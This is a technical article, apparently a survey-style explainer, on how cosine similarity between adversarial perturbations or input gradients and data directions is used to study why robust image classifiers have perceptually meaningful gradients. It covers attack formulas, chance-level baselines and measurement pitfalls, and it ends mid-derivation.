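# Cosine similarity between adversarial perturbations and data directions as a measure of perceptual meaning

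## Adversarial perturbations and the question of what they look like

An adversarial perturbation is a small vector that changes a classifier's decision when added to its input. When the input is a photograph, the perturbation is a list of changes to pixel values, so anyone can scale it up and view it as an image. On an ordinary image classifier, it looks like coloured static. On a classifier trained to withstand such changes, the same attack tends to produce recognisable features of the target class, such as stripes on a horse when the target is "zebra".

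In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) compared an ordinary network with robust ones, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed the pixels of an image to push it toward a chosen class, with the same limit on the total change for every network. The ordinary network gave a grainy version of the original photograph, while the robust networks gave images with coherent features of the chosen class. They called the robust networks' behaviour "perceptually-aligned gradients" and wrote that its root cause was still unclear.

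One proposed explanation is geometric. Real photographs vary far more along some directions in pixel space than along others. A perturbation may look like something when it points along a direction in which real images vary, and like noise when it does not. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and such a data direction measures how closely they align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

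### Size limits

An image is a vector $x$ of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the perturbation added to it. The perturbed image $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example, a term that comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the shortest perturbation that moves an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, and for every image they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. For AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, and their illustrations magnify the differences tenfold. The definition has changed little since then, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from two pictures that look identical to a person but get different labels.

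Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$ by its $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and a limit on it allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly fixed. The $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on it allows small changes to every pixel at once.

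Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). Some search for the smallest perturbation that moves an input across the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. Others set a size limit $\varepsilon$ and search within it for the perturbation that most increases the loss, the number that training reduces.

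The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

### The best perturbation of a linear score

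A linear classifier shows where the direction comes from. Let the score of a class be $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with one weight per pixel. Adding $\delta$ changes the score by

$$w\cdot\delta=\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. With the $\ell_2$ length capped at $\varepsilon$, only the cosine is left to choose, and it is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as $w$. The best perturbation is therefore $\delta=\varepsilon\, w/\|w\|_2$. Since $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the input, this is the direction of the input gradient.

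Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of how much the others change. Pixel $i$ contributes $w_i\delta_i$ to the gain, which is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The best perturbation is therefore $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, with a gain of $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For example, if two pixels have weights 4 and −3 and the limit is 1, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation is (0.8, −0.6), which is parallel to the weights and has a gain of 5. The best $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is (1, −1), which has a gain of 7 but is not parallel to the weights.

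Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a perturbation under the $\ell_\infty$ limit can change a linear model's output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $n$ is the number of pixels. The change therefore grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. When they tried this on a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, with $\varepsilon=0.25$, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For this classifier, the optimal perturbation is exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the weights, but they found that a person could not readily see that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. Evidently, a perturbation can be unrecognisable even without a deep network.

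For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss at the image in place of a linear model's weights, giving the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. On a photograph classifier, a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.007$ was enough to change the label.

Using the loss gradient as a stand-in for an adversarial perturbation treats the network as linear around the image. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), this linearity was by then the generally accepted explanation of adversarial examples. The approximation's accuracy depends on the distance from the image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation and the loss gradient are closely aligned in most networks. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more often along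 the fast-gradient-sign direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption of a single linear region. The gradient is therefore a fair stand-in for a very short perturbation but doubtful for a long one, so a cosine computed with the gradient may not hold for a longer perturbation.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack copes with the bending by taking many short steps. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker

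1. starts at the image, or at a random point within the allowed distance of it;
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes a short step that raises the loss;
3. pulls the result back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the limit, and repeats from step 2.

In the $\ell_\infty$ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, one round is

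$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points around the same image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points lay far apart, with angles close to 90° between them. They also saw the correlation between perturbation and gradient weaken as the perturbation grew. So an image has many different adversarial perturbations, and no single data direction can lie close to all of them.

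Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it stands, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and then attacks the adjusted network afresh. In symbols, it looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

with $S$ the set of allowed perturbations. The gain in robustness is large and costs some ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured 92.2% accuracy for a standard network on clean images and 0.08% under attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Adversarial training against the same limit gave 86.5% and 57.8%.

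### The first reports

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed in 2014 that adversarial training made a digit network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues mention two other earlier results. In a 2015 talk, Goodfellow showed that attacks on radial basis function networks, an older type of network, resemble the target digit. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large input gradients during training and found the same resemblance for digits and characters.

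Tsipras and colleagues reported the effect for adversarially trained networks in May 2018, on photographs as well as digits. They first plotted the loss gradient at each pixel, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradient followed edges and other features that matter to a viewer in robust networks, but had no coherent pattern in standard ones. The images that PGD produced from robust networks could often pass for samples of another class, while those from standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

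To make the changes visible, they allowed the attack much larger perturbations than the networks had met in training. These are their $\ell_2$ limits:

| Images | Limit in training | Limit for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset with merged classes) | 1 | 40 | 40 |

On a 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours, a perturbation of length 40 typically changes each value by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.003 for a perturbation of length 1. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations of this larger size can change what an image shows. The well-known pictures therefore show the effect of perturbations far larger than those that are hard to see. However, size does not explain the contrast with standard networks, because the perturbations for those networks had the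 same size limit and still looked like noise.

A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) put this observation to practical use in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. Using only targeted PGD on one robust classifier per dataset, they generated images from a random start, filled in missing regions, and turned horses into zebras and sketches into photographs. They took this as a sign that robust models have "more human-aligned gradients".

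Santurkar and colleagues' measurements are more mixed than their pictures. Their ImageNet samples reached an Inception Score of 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, they did much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so may well inflate the scoring network's confidence. They also found that the gradients of a robust horse-and-zebra classifier, trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, did not give a meaningful translation, and they suspect that a network can rely on backgrounds for such an easy task. Robustness brings out the features a network has learned, and these may differ from the ones a person would look for.

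### The data manifold

The geometric explanation requires a way to describe the directions in which images vary. Natural images are assumed to lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations, nearly all of which look like static. The manifold is like a curved sheet of paper hanging in a room, and the tangent space at a point is like a flat card touching the sheet there. Any short step from that point splits into a part along the card (on-manifold) and a part perpendicular to it (off-manifold).

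Moving an image of a handwritten 7 along the data manifold might tilt or thicken the stroke, while moving it off the manifold might add speckle that no pen would leave. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes one common explanation of adversarial examples, which is that they push inputs off the manifold in this way.

The tangent space approximates the data manifold only near the point where they touch. Because the manifold curves, a long straight step from an image of a 3 to an image of a 7 could start and end on it but leave it in between. The tangent space is therefore a better reference for gradients and very small perturbations than for changes as large as those in the 2018 pictures. The manifold of natural photographs also can't be observed directly, so every measurement against it relies on an estimate.

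### Imperceptible, recognisable, predictive

Discussions of what perturbations "mean" often run together three properties.

A perturbation is imperceptible if people do not notice it in the image. Whether they notice it depends mostly on its size and on how they view the image. The limit $\varepsilon$ is supposed to keep the perturbation small enough to go unnoticed.

A perturbation is recognisable if people can name what it shows when it is amplified. The sign pattern for 3s and 7s at $\varepsilon=0.25$ is easy to see but shows nothing nameable. Conversely, perturbations too faint to notice can contain a recognisable pattern under noise that differs from one network to the next. When *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from many separately trained networks, shapes like those of a frog emerged.

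A perturbation is predictive if it carries information about class labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label across the data. It is non-robust if an allowed perturbation can destroy that correlation. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbations of standard networks exploit useful, non-robust features that people cannot make sense of. If they are right, a perturbation that looks like static can still reflect a real regularity in the data, so showing that a perturbation is related to the data does not show that anyone could recognise it.

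### The alignment hypothesis

Tsipras and colleagues explained their pictures by invariance rather than by angles. They argued that people ignore small changes to pixels, and that adversarial training makes a network invariant to them too, leaving it with features closer to those people use.

Geometric explanations followed in 2019. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) proposed in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that gradients look meaningful because adversarial training confines them closer to the image manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) later measured the share of the gradient that lies in the manifold's tangent space. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) attributes the effect to alignment between the gradient and the image vector, a link that holds strictly only for linear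 models. Ilyas and colleagues showed, in a model with two Gaussian classes, that a standard classifier's gradients can point well away from the direction that leads from one class to the other.

These proposals share the hypothesis that alignment with data explains recognisability. It claims that the perturbations of robust networks point along data directions more than those of ordinary networks do, and that people recognise the perturbations because of this alignment. Cosine similarity can settle the first claim once the data direction is fixed. The second could be false even if the first is true, for instance if adversarial training also made perturbations smoother and people recognised them because of their smoothness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that perceptual alignment peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines.

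In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still described robust models as "seemingly" closer to human intuition and treated this as needing confirmation. The 2019 proposals also define the data direction differently. This matters because a perturbation can be closely aligned with the difference between two classes but nearly orthogonal to the image it alters.

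## Ways to compute alignment and what a value means

Every version of the measure compares a vector $u$ from the classifier, which can be an adversarial perturbation or an input gradient, with a direction or subspace from the data. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so scaling up a perturbation for display does not change its alignment.

### Five measures

The simplest data direction is the difference of two class means. If $\mu_s$ is the average image of the original class and $\mu_t$ the average image of the class that the perturbation leads to, the alignment is

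$$\cos(u,\mu_t-\mu_s)=\frac{u\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_s)}{\|u\|_2\,\|\mu_t-\mu_s\|_2}.$$

A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the image in nearly the same direction as going from the average image of one class to the average image of the other. This direction is the same for every image in the class, whatever its pose or lighting. It works well for centred digits, whose averages are still legible. Photographs show objects at any position and angle, so their average is a blur of colour and background, and a high cosine may have little to do with the object.

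Another version uses the image itself. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* defines alignment as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla\Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\Psi$ is the score of the predicted class and $\theta$ the angle between the image and the gradient of that score. This $\alpha$ is a length, so an image with larger pixel values gets a larger value at the same angle, and only division by $\|x\|_2$ makes it a cosine. (The length is useful for linear classifiers, where it can equal the distance to the decision boundary.) It shows how strongly the image reappears in the gradient, with either sign.

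These two measures can give very different values. Suppose a perturbation turns a white 3 on a black background into an 8 by drawing the missing left side. It changes only pixels whose value is 0, so its inner product with the image is 0. Its cosine with the difference between the average 8 and the average 3 could still be high, because that difference also has ink on the left. The same study describes this problem for MNIST: a gradient in the black regions adds nothing to the inner product but still increases the denominator, even when it correctly marks the absence of a stroke.

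A third version replaces the single direction with a subspace. Let $P$ be the projection onto the tangent space at the image. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* measures the share

$$\frac{\|Pu\|_2}{\|u\|_2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the nearest vector in the tangent space. It runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign. It shows whether a small step along $u$ would keep the image natural, without regard to which class the step leads towards. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* works with the squared length outside the tangent space instead, $\|u-Pu\|_2^2/\|u\|_2^2$, which is 1 minus the square of the share. A share of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an off-manifold fraction of 0.75. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, use the term "manifold aligned gradients" for gradients that follow the data manifold,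 and add a term to the training loss to encourage them.

The subspace spanned by the leading principal components takes less computation to find than the tangent space. These components are the $k$ perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ along which the whole dataset varies most, and the share of $u$'s length that lies in their subspace is $\sqrt{\sum_i\cos^2(u,v_i)}$. This subspace is the same for all images, while the tangent space changes from image to image. Directions of large variance also don't necessarily separate classes. Overall brightness, for example, varies a great deal among photographs of any object.

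A picture of the projected part $Pu$ is weak evidence of alignment. Every vector in the tangent space is a combination of natural changes to the image, so even random noise looks structured after projection. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* illustrates this with random vectors. The projected picture represents the original vector $u$ only if $Pu$ makes up a large share of $u$.

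The fourth comparison is with the score of a generative model, the gradient of the log-density of the data. A diffusion model provides an estimate of it through its denoiser $D(x,\sigma)$, a network that takes an image with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns its best guess at the clean image:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x,\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score therefore points from the noisy image towards the guess. The cosine between the score and the classifier's vector would show whether moving along that vector makes the image more probable. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) use a similar cosine in a training loss in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*. They add a little noise to an image and train a classifier's gradient to point back towards the clean image.

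*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* compares gradients with the score but does not use a cosine. It feeds both to AlexNet as pictures and compares the network's internal activations, a measure called LPIPS that agrees well with human judgements of similarity. The result is closer to what people see and further from geometry, so it cannot by itself show that an angle in pixel space explains the appearance. The study treats the score as a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier, which nobody has. By Bayes' rule, however,

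$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

so an ideal classifier's gradient is the score of one class minus the score of all images together. The two scores share whatever makes any photograph look natural, and the subtraction removes it. Even a perfect classifier could then have a cosine well below 1 with the score of its class.

The last measure compares two subspaces by averaging the cosines of their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The mean cosine is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular.

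Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, apply this to what they call a network's perceptual manifold, the set of all images the network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sample the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence is high enough. They then compare the leading principal components of these samples with those of real images, using enough real-image components to cover 90% of the variance. The value describes all the images that a network classifies with high confidence as, for example, a cat, and may differ from the alignment of a small perturbation of one photograph.

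### Chance levels

Even a random direction has some alignment with the data. Let $u$ be a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, and let the first axis point along the data direction. The cosine is then the first coordinate, $u_1$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so $\mathbb{E}[u_1^2]=1/d$, and the root-mean-square cosine is $1/\sqrt d$.

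If we rotate the axes so that the first $k$ span a given $k$-dimensional subspace, the share of a random unit vector $u$'s squared length that lies in the subspace is $u_1^2+\dots+u_k^2$. Its expected value is $k/d$, so the chance level for the cosine is $\sqrt{k/d}$. For two random subspaces of $k$ and $m$ dimensions, with $k \le m$, the root-mean-square cosine of the principal angles is $\sqrt{m/d}$.

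| Images | Pixel values | Compared with | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | one direction | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 dimensions | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 20 dimensions | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 144 dimensions | 0.22 |
| Digits, 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 10 dimensions | 0.10 |
| Digits, 256 by 256 | 65,536 | 10 dimensions | 0.012 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | one direction | 0.0026 |

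On CIFAR-10, a cosine of 0.1 with a single data direction is 5.5 times chance. A random direction would have a cosine at least this large, in absolute value, about three times in a hundred million. The perturbation is therefore related to the data direction, but its component along that direction has only $0.1^2$, or 1%, of its squared length, and the other 99% can dominate how it looks. If 0.1 is instead the share of the perturbation's length inside a 20-dimensional subspace, it is only 1.2 times chance and hardly worth reporting.

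The dimension $k$ is an estimate. Salvatore and colleagues estimate from nearest-neighbour distances that the images of one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions. They get about 10 from the participation ratio, $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. This ratio equals $k$ if $k$ components share the variance equally and is lower if a few dominate. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* used 144 dimensions for CIFAR-10. The chance level for similar images therefore ranges from 0.057 to 0.22, so a share of 0.2 could be well above chance or slightly below it.

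Dividing the cosine by its chance level does not make datasets comparable either. If each pixel in both the perturbation and the data direction is replaced by a block of four identical pixels, the cosine stays the same but the chance level halves. The ratio therefore doubles, although the pictures contain nothing new.

A random direction is also an easy baseline to beat, because its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, while data directions are mostly smooth. Suppose a perturbation is a random mix of only the coarsest 1% of patterns, about 31 dimensions on CIFAR-10. Its root-mean-square cosine with a data direction made of the same patterns is $1/\sqrt{31}$, or 0.18, which is ten times the usual chance level even though the perturbation contains no information about classes. A stricter control would compare the perturbation with the mean difference for the wrong pair of classes, which is just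 as smooth. Choosing the data direction after seeing the perturbation also inflates the value. The best of 50,000 independent random directions would reach about 0.08 by chance.

### What else moves the value

Centring, which means subtracting the mean pixel value, matters most for the cosine with the image itself. If an image's pixel values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its uniform grey component accounts for 80% of its squared length. If the gradient has no uniform component and its cosine with the centred image is 0.2, its cosine with the raw image is only 0.09.

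*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two MNIST networks that compute the same function, one on pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other on values from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are identical, but methods that multiply the gradient by the input produce different saliency maps. The cosine with the image also depends on the pixel range. With values from 0 to 1, the black background is 0, so only the strokes contribute, while with values from −1 to 0, the brightest strokes are 0, so almost all of the cosine comes from the background. The difference of class means doesn't have this problem, because a constant added to every image cancels.

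Rescaling the colours can change any cosine that uses a gradient. Suppose an image has only two values, and the data direction and the gradient are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If the first value is then stored in units half as large, its numbers double and the data direction becomes (2, 1). The gradient becomes (0.5, 1), because one new unit has half the effect, and the cosine falls to 0.8. By contrast, a perturbation of (1, 1) would become (2, 1) and stay parallel to the data direction. The effect is small if all channels have similar scales, but converting to another colour space could make it large.

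The attack's size limit also changes the direction. An $\ell_\infty$ attack on a linear score uses only the signs of the gradient $g$, and the cosine between the two is

$$\cos(g,\mathrm{sign}(g))=\frac{\sum_i|g_i|}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2}.$$

If the entries of $g$ come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, the cosine between $g$ and $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ is close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. It is lower for a more uneven gradient. If nearly all of the gradient is spread equally over a tenth of the pixels, the cosine is 0.32. If a Gaussian-like gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with some widely spread data direction, keeping only the gradient's signs would lower that cosine to about 0.08. Results for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same network.

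Researchers have to estimate the tangent space, which adds another source of error. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* estimates it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to $k$ numbers and then rebuilds it with a decoder. Varying one of the $k$ numbers slightly changes the rebuilt image in one direction, and the $k$ directions together span the tangent space. For simple digits, the researchers train the classifier on new images generated by the decoder, so the manifold is known exactly. For harder datasets, they train it on rebuilt versions of the original images.

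A more realistic autoencoder would not necessarily improve the measurement. The most realistic ones need a latent dimension $k$ nearly as large as the number of pixel values $d$, and when $k=d$, every vector has a share of 1. The autoencoder therefore has to compress the image severely, which tends to lose fine detail, so its tangent spaces may favour smooth gradients whether or not the true manifold does. Comparing networks on the same estimated manifold is safer than interpreting the absolute value.

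Averaging over images can turn a weak alignment into a strong one. Suppose that each of 100 perturbations has a cosine of 0.1 with the same data direction, and that their remaining parts are independent. The average of the cosines is 0.1. If one averages the perturbations first, the remaining parts mostly cancel, and the cosine of the average is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.01+0.99/100}}\approx 0.71.$$

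This may be why shapes emerged when researchers averaged perturbations from many networks. An averaged perturbation can have a high cosine similarity to a data direction even when the individual perturbations look like static.

Signs also affect averages. Cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 average to 0, while their absolute values average to 0.1. For random directions, the absolute values always average above 0, at about 0.014 on CIFAR-10. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* reports medians instead of means because a few images gave extreme results, particularly under its simplest attack.

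### The logit shift

A classifier with $C$ classes usually ends in $C$ raw scores, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_C(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

and the usual loss for the correct class $i$ is $-\log p_i$. Many studies use the gradient of a single logit, often that of the predicted class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that this gradient can be almost anything without any change to the classifier's behaviour.

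Their argument is short. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, so that $\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x)$. Each term of the softmax gains the factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities are the same for every input, and so are the loss, its gradient and all differences between logits. But the gradient of a single logit is now

$$\nabla\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x).$$

If a logit gradient has length 1 and is perpendicular to a unit data direction $v$, adding $g(x)=10\,v\cdot x$ to every logit raises the gradient's cosine with $v$ from 0 to $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995. The classifier's decisions, confidence and adversarial examples stay the same. Choosing $g=-f_i$ instead makes the logit of class $i$ constant, so its gradient is zero and has no direction.

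*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes the same case with a network altered so that its explanations change while its output probabilities do not. The alteration was deliberate, but ordinary training does not rule out a similar shift common to all logits. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training does not push such a shift to follow the features of an image. Two networks could thus differ in single-logit alignment while agreeing on every prediction.

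Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation for why the logit gradients of real networks have any structure. They treat $e^{f_i(x)}$ as an unnormalised density of images in class $i$. If all classes are equally common, then $\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x\mid y=i)$, where $p_\theta$ is the density implied by the network. The logit gradient is then the score of a generative model implicit in the classifier. Adding $g$ changes which images are probable under this model, but not which class is most probable for a given image. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients look meaningful when the implicit model happens to be close to the real distribution. On this view, single-logit alignment is a property of the implicit model and need not reflect how the classifier decides.

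This problem affects some of the measures above. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so a shift could change the shares it computes. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* also starts from a single logit, but adds a version that replaces $\Psi$ with the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest competitor, where the shift cancels.

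It cancels in the loss gradient too, which is a weighted sum of such differences:

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_i)=\sum_j p_j\,(\nabla f_j-\nabla f_i).$$

With two classes, the loss gradient is parallel to the gradient of the logit difference. The shift also doesn't affect an adversarial perturbation found by raising the loss.

Adversarial training does not favor the original network over one with shifted logits, because the two have the same loss at every input, attacked or not. Bojan and colleagues argue that robust classifiers resist this kind of manipulation because the attacks used in adversarial training depend on the gradient, but that can't be right for the logit shift. Their own method avoids the problem because it uses the gradient of a log-probability.

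Srinivas and Fleuret also show that loss gradients can differ greatly between networks whose losses are nearly equal. For example, adding the ripple $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,v\cdot x)$ to one logit changes the logit by at most 0.001 but changes its gradient by up to 10. The ripple would usually barely change the shortest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. When the gradient and the perturbation give different cosines, the perturbation's cosine better reflects the classifier's decisions.

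### What pixel cosines leave out about vision

Cosine similarity does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, although edges, strokes and textures do. Shuffling the pixels of a perturbation and a data direction in the same way turns both into static but leaves their cosine unchanged.

A perturbation can be meaningful to people and still have a low cosine with a data direction, because the cosine depends on where a pattern sits in the image. If a pattern of smooth stripes that repeats every eight pixels is moved sideways by two pixels, a person sees the same stripes, but the cosine between the original and the shifted pattern is 0. After a shift of four pixels, light and dark have changed places and the cosine is −1. A perturbation could therefore add convincing zebra stripes to a horse and have no alignment with the stripes of any particular zebra, or with the average of many.

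Whether a perturbation is recognisable also depends on its spatial frequency, the fineness of its pattern. Suppose that two perturbations both have a cosine of 0.1 with the same coarse data direction. The other 99% of the squared length is pixel-sized static in the first and broad blotches in the second. The first is much more likely to be recognisable, because a slight blur or a few steps back would largely remove the static, while no blur can separate the blotches from the data direction. Salvatore and colleagues compare frequencies separately from angles for their network samples, using the fact that the power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency.

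Pixel distances have similar limits. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, show two altered versions of a handwritten 3. Their $\ell_2$ distances from the original are 2.69 and 2.67, and their $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances are nearly equal too. One is barely recognisable, while the other is still easy to read. To tell them apart, they use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which in its simple form is

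$$\frac{c_1+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{c_1+\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\cdot\frac{c_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{c_2+\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two images, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their mean pixel values, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern through the variances and covariance of the pixel values. The index is 0.39 for the ruined digit and 0.58 for the readable one.

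SSIM is closer to a cosine than it looks. If the two images have the same contrast and the constants are negligible, its second factor is their correlation, which is the cosine between them after centring. In this form, SSIM is as sensitive to position as the cosine is. Hameed and György cite work by Sharif and colleagues, who found that perceptual similarity measures also fail when an image is shifted or rotated.

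## Linear classifiers, where the angle fixes the robustness

A linear classifier avoids many of these difficulties. Its input gradient is the same weight vector at every image, and its decision boundary is flat. The cosine between the weights and the difference of the class means therefore determines how far the images lie from the boundary on average.

### The deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, compared linear classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two class means $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$, and its weights point along the unit vector

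$$b=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2}.$$

For any other classifier with unit weight vector $w$, they call the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $b$ the deviation angle. Its cosine is the alignment of $w$ with the difference of class means.

They measure the strength of adversarial examples with mirror images. Reflecting an image in the boundary gives the closest image that the classifier assigns to the other class with equal confidence. In their strict sense, a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflecting each class gives exactly the other class, so that a mirrored 3 is a genuine 7. At the other extreme, the mirror image almost coincides with the original and still gets the other label. If $m(\mu_-)$ is the mirror image of the mean $\mu_-$, the adversarial strength is

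$$s=\arctan\frac{\|\mu_+-m(\mu_-)\|_2}{\|\mu_--m(\mu_-)\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the mirrored mean and the mean of the other class, and the denominator is the distance the mean moved when mirrored.

Suppose that the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, which are $2R$ apart. The mean $\mu_-$ lies $R\cos\theta$ from the boundary, so it is $2R\cos\theta$ from its mirror image. The two means and the mirror image form a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse $2R$, and the remaining side, which is the numerator, has length $2R\sin\theta$. The ratio is therefore $\tan\theta$, and the strength is $\theta$.

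If the boundary is off-centre, adversarial examples are stronger for the class it lies closer to, and the angle alone no longer gives the strength. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, avoid this condition by averaging over both classes. With equally many images in each class, the constant term of the score cancels, and the mean distance to the boundary is

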